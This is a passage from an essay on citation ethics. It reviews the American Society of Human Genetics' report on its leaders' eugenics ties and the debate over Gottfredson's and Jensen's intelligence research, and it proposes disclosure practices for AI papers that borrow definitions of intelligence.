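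According to the 2023 report by the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), nine of the society's presidents had also been directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society, three of them while they led ASHG. The report also describes how one of the nine, Claude Nash Herndon, performed involuntary sterilisations in North Carolina. In ASHG's *STATEMENT American Society of Human Genetics Board of Directors On The Report*, the board apologised for these leaders' part in eugenics and for the society's silence when others misused genetics. It stopped naming awards after people and promised to publish the report in the society's journal to make it part of the scientific record.

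Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, praise ASHG's effort but find serious errors. ASHG lists abortion among the policies that eugenicists promoted, but the American Eugenics Society's 1926 catechism called abortion murder. ASHG also presents the geneticist H. J. Muller only as a critic of eugenics. Muller attacked its racism and snobbery in 1932, but in the same text he wrote that sterilising "imbeciles" was "of course unquestionable". He also proposed inseminating large numbers of women with sperm from men of superior intellect.

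A sentence about a source's history is a factual claim and needs checking like any other. Muller, for example, was both a eugenicist and a critic of eugenics, so either label alone would mislead. Resta and Paul also ask why ASHG waited so long, since historians had documented its leaders' involvement in eugenics for more than 30 years.

### Would these duties suppress research?

Gottfredson would probably see such duties as another form of pressure on her field. In *Suppressing Intelligence Research* (2003), she argues that psychologists have punished work on intelligence so severely that many scholars censor themselves. She reports that after Jensen published his 1969 article, he received death threats and needed bodyguards, and a bomb squad examined his mail. One professor told her that seeing how people treated Jensen had made her change fields. Gottfredson thinks this suppression hurts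 the people critics want to protect, because schools and employers then base their policies on false beliefs about ability.

Her evidence about editors is more relevant to citation. She reports that Nathan Glazer, editor of *The Public Interest*, rejected one of her papers in 1986 for social reasons, although he found it scientifically sound. Charles Kiesler of *American Psychologist* told Jensen in 1980 that, as editor, he should not accept anything "less than absolutely impeccable" on such a controversial subject.

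A double standard of this kind distorts what readers see. Suppose researchers write ten equally good papers on each side of a question. If editors accept eight from one side and four from the other, the published papers favor the first side two to one, although the full set is evenly split. Disclosure rules could have a similar effect if only authors who cite Jensen or Gottfredson had to follow them.

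Gottfredson also cites a 1984 survey of about 600 experts to show that a silent majority agreed with Jensen. In the survey, 45 per cent of the experts attributed the gap between black and white Americans' IQs to both genes and environment. That was the most common answer but not a majority, and it covers every view from genes explaining a hundredth of the gap to genes explaining nearly all of it. The survey does support her view that more experts took Jensen's side in private than in public.

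Jensen's opponents also kept quiet. ASHG reports that it revived a committee in 1969 in response to Jensen's article, but the committee issued no statement because it "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". It could still have said that Jensen had not proved his claims. Fear of controversy therefore deprived readers in those years of research, and also of criticism that geneticists could have provided.

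The same duties should apply to everyone. An author who cites Gould for the claim that army tests helped bring about the Immigration Act of 1924 should mention Snyderman and Herrnstein's search of the congressional record. An author who cites Snyderman and Herrnstein should mention that Herrnstein was a prominent defender of testing. Neither has to drop the source or condemn anyone. Some researchers may still avoid a source because they do not want to write the extra sentence. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than having a paper rejected, and authors can limit it by disclosing only what affects a reader's judgement.

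That limit also addresses the complaint that disclosure punishes people for their associations. Carroll signed the 1994 statement, but his signature doesn't help anyone judge his analysis of test results. The Pioneer Fund's grants do matter when an author presents the signatories as independent experts.

Honouring a researcher is separate from citing their work, which only identifies a source. Gottfredson objects that American psychological societies gave Jensen no awards after 1969, but a society with good reason to withhold an award could still expect its members to cite his work where they used it. In a similar case in medicine, doctors renamed Wegener's granulomatosis, a disease of the blood vessels, because of Friedrich Wegener's Nazi past, and an American medical college revoked an award it had given him. *Orthopaedic Eponyms* notes that teachers now ask students why the name changed,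 so the new name has helped people remember the history.

Technical authors may lack the time and training for historical research, but few of their references need it. A paper on language models may cite 60 sources but rely on perhaps only one or two for authority from another field. Authors can also share the work. If 500 of them each spent two hours investigating the 1994 statement, the total would be 1,000 hours. If a historian instead spent 20 hours writing a reliable note on it and each author spent ten minutes reading the note, the total would be about 103 hours.

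### What reviewers, preprint servers and laboratories could do

Reviewers could ask authors why they cite a source from outside their field. If the citation is there to make the introduction sound scientific, the authors can remove it before publication and avoid a later correction. Reviewers should ask critics of AI the same question, and they should not demand statements of belief.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the next year it introduced a checklist. Such a checklist could include a question about borrowed definitions, though an author could answer it without reading the source.

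Many AI papers reach readers before any reviewer sees them. arXiv, the server that hosts most AI preprints, keeps earlier versions and has a comments field where authors can describe what they changed. It could require a sentence there whenever authors replace a paper. The reference manager Zotero already warns users when an article they have saved appears in Retraction Watch's database of retractions, but it has no comparable warning for an article like Gottfredson's.

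Laboratories could ask a psychologist or historian to read the introduction to any paper that makes claims about intelligence. An hour of such review might have saved Bubeck's team from having to correct its paper. Laboratories could also learn from audits of training data. Birhane's thesis on her own audits recommends "dataset audit cards" to accompany image collections. A similar card for a widely used source could record who wrote it, who funded it, what critics have found and which parts people usually borrow. The parallel is limited, because a program learns from the offensive labels in its training data but not from the references in a paper about it. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions would be a sensible place to start, with a short note beside Gottfredson's entry.
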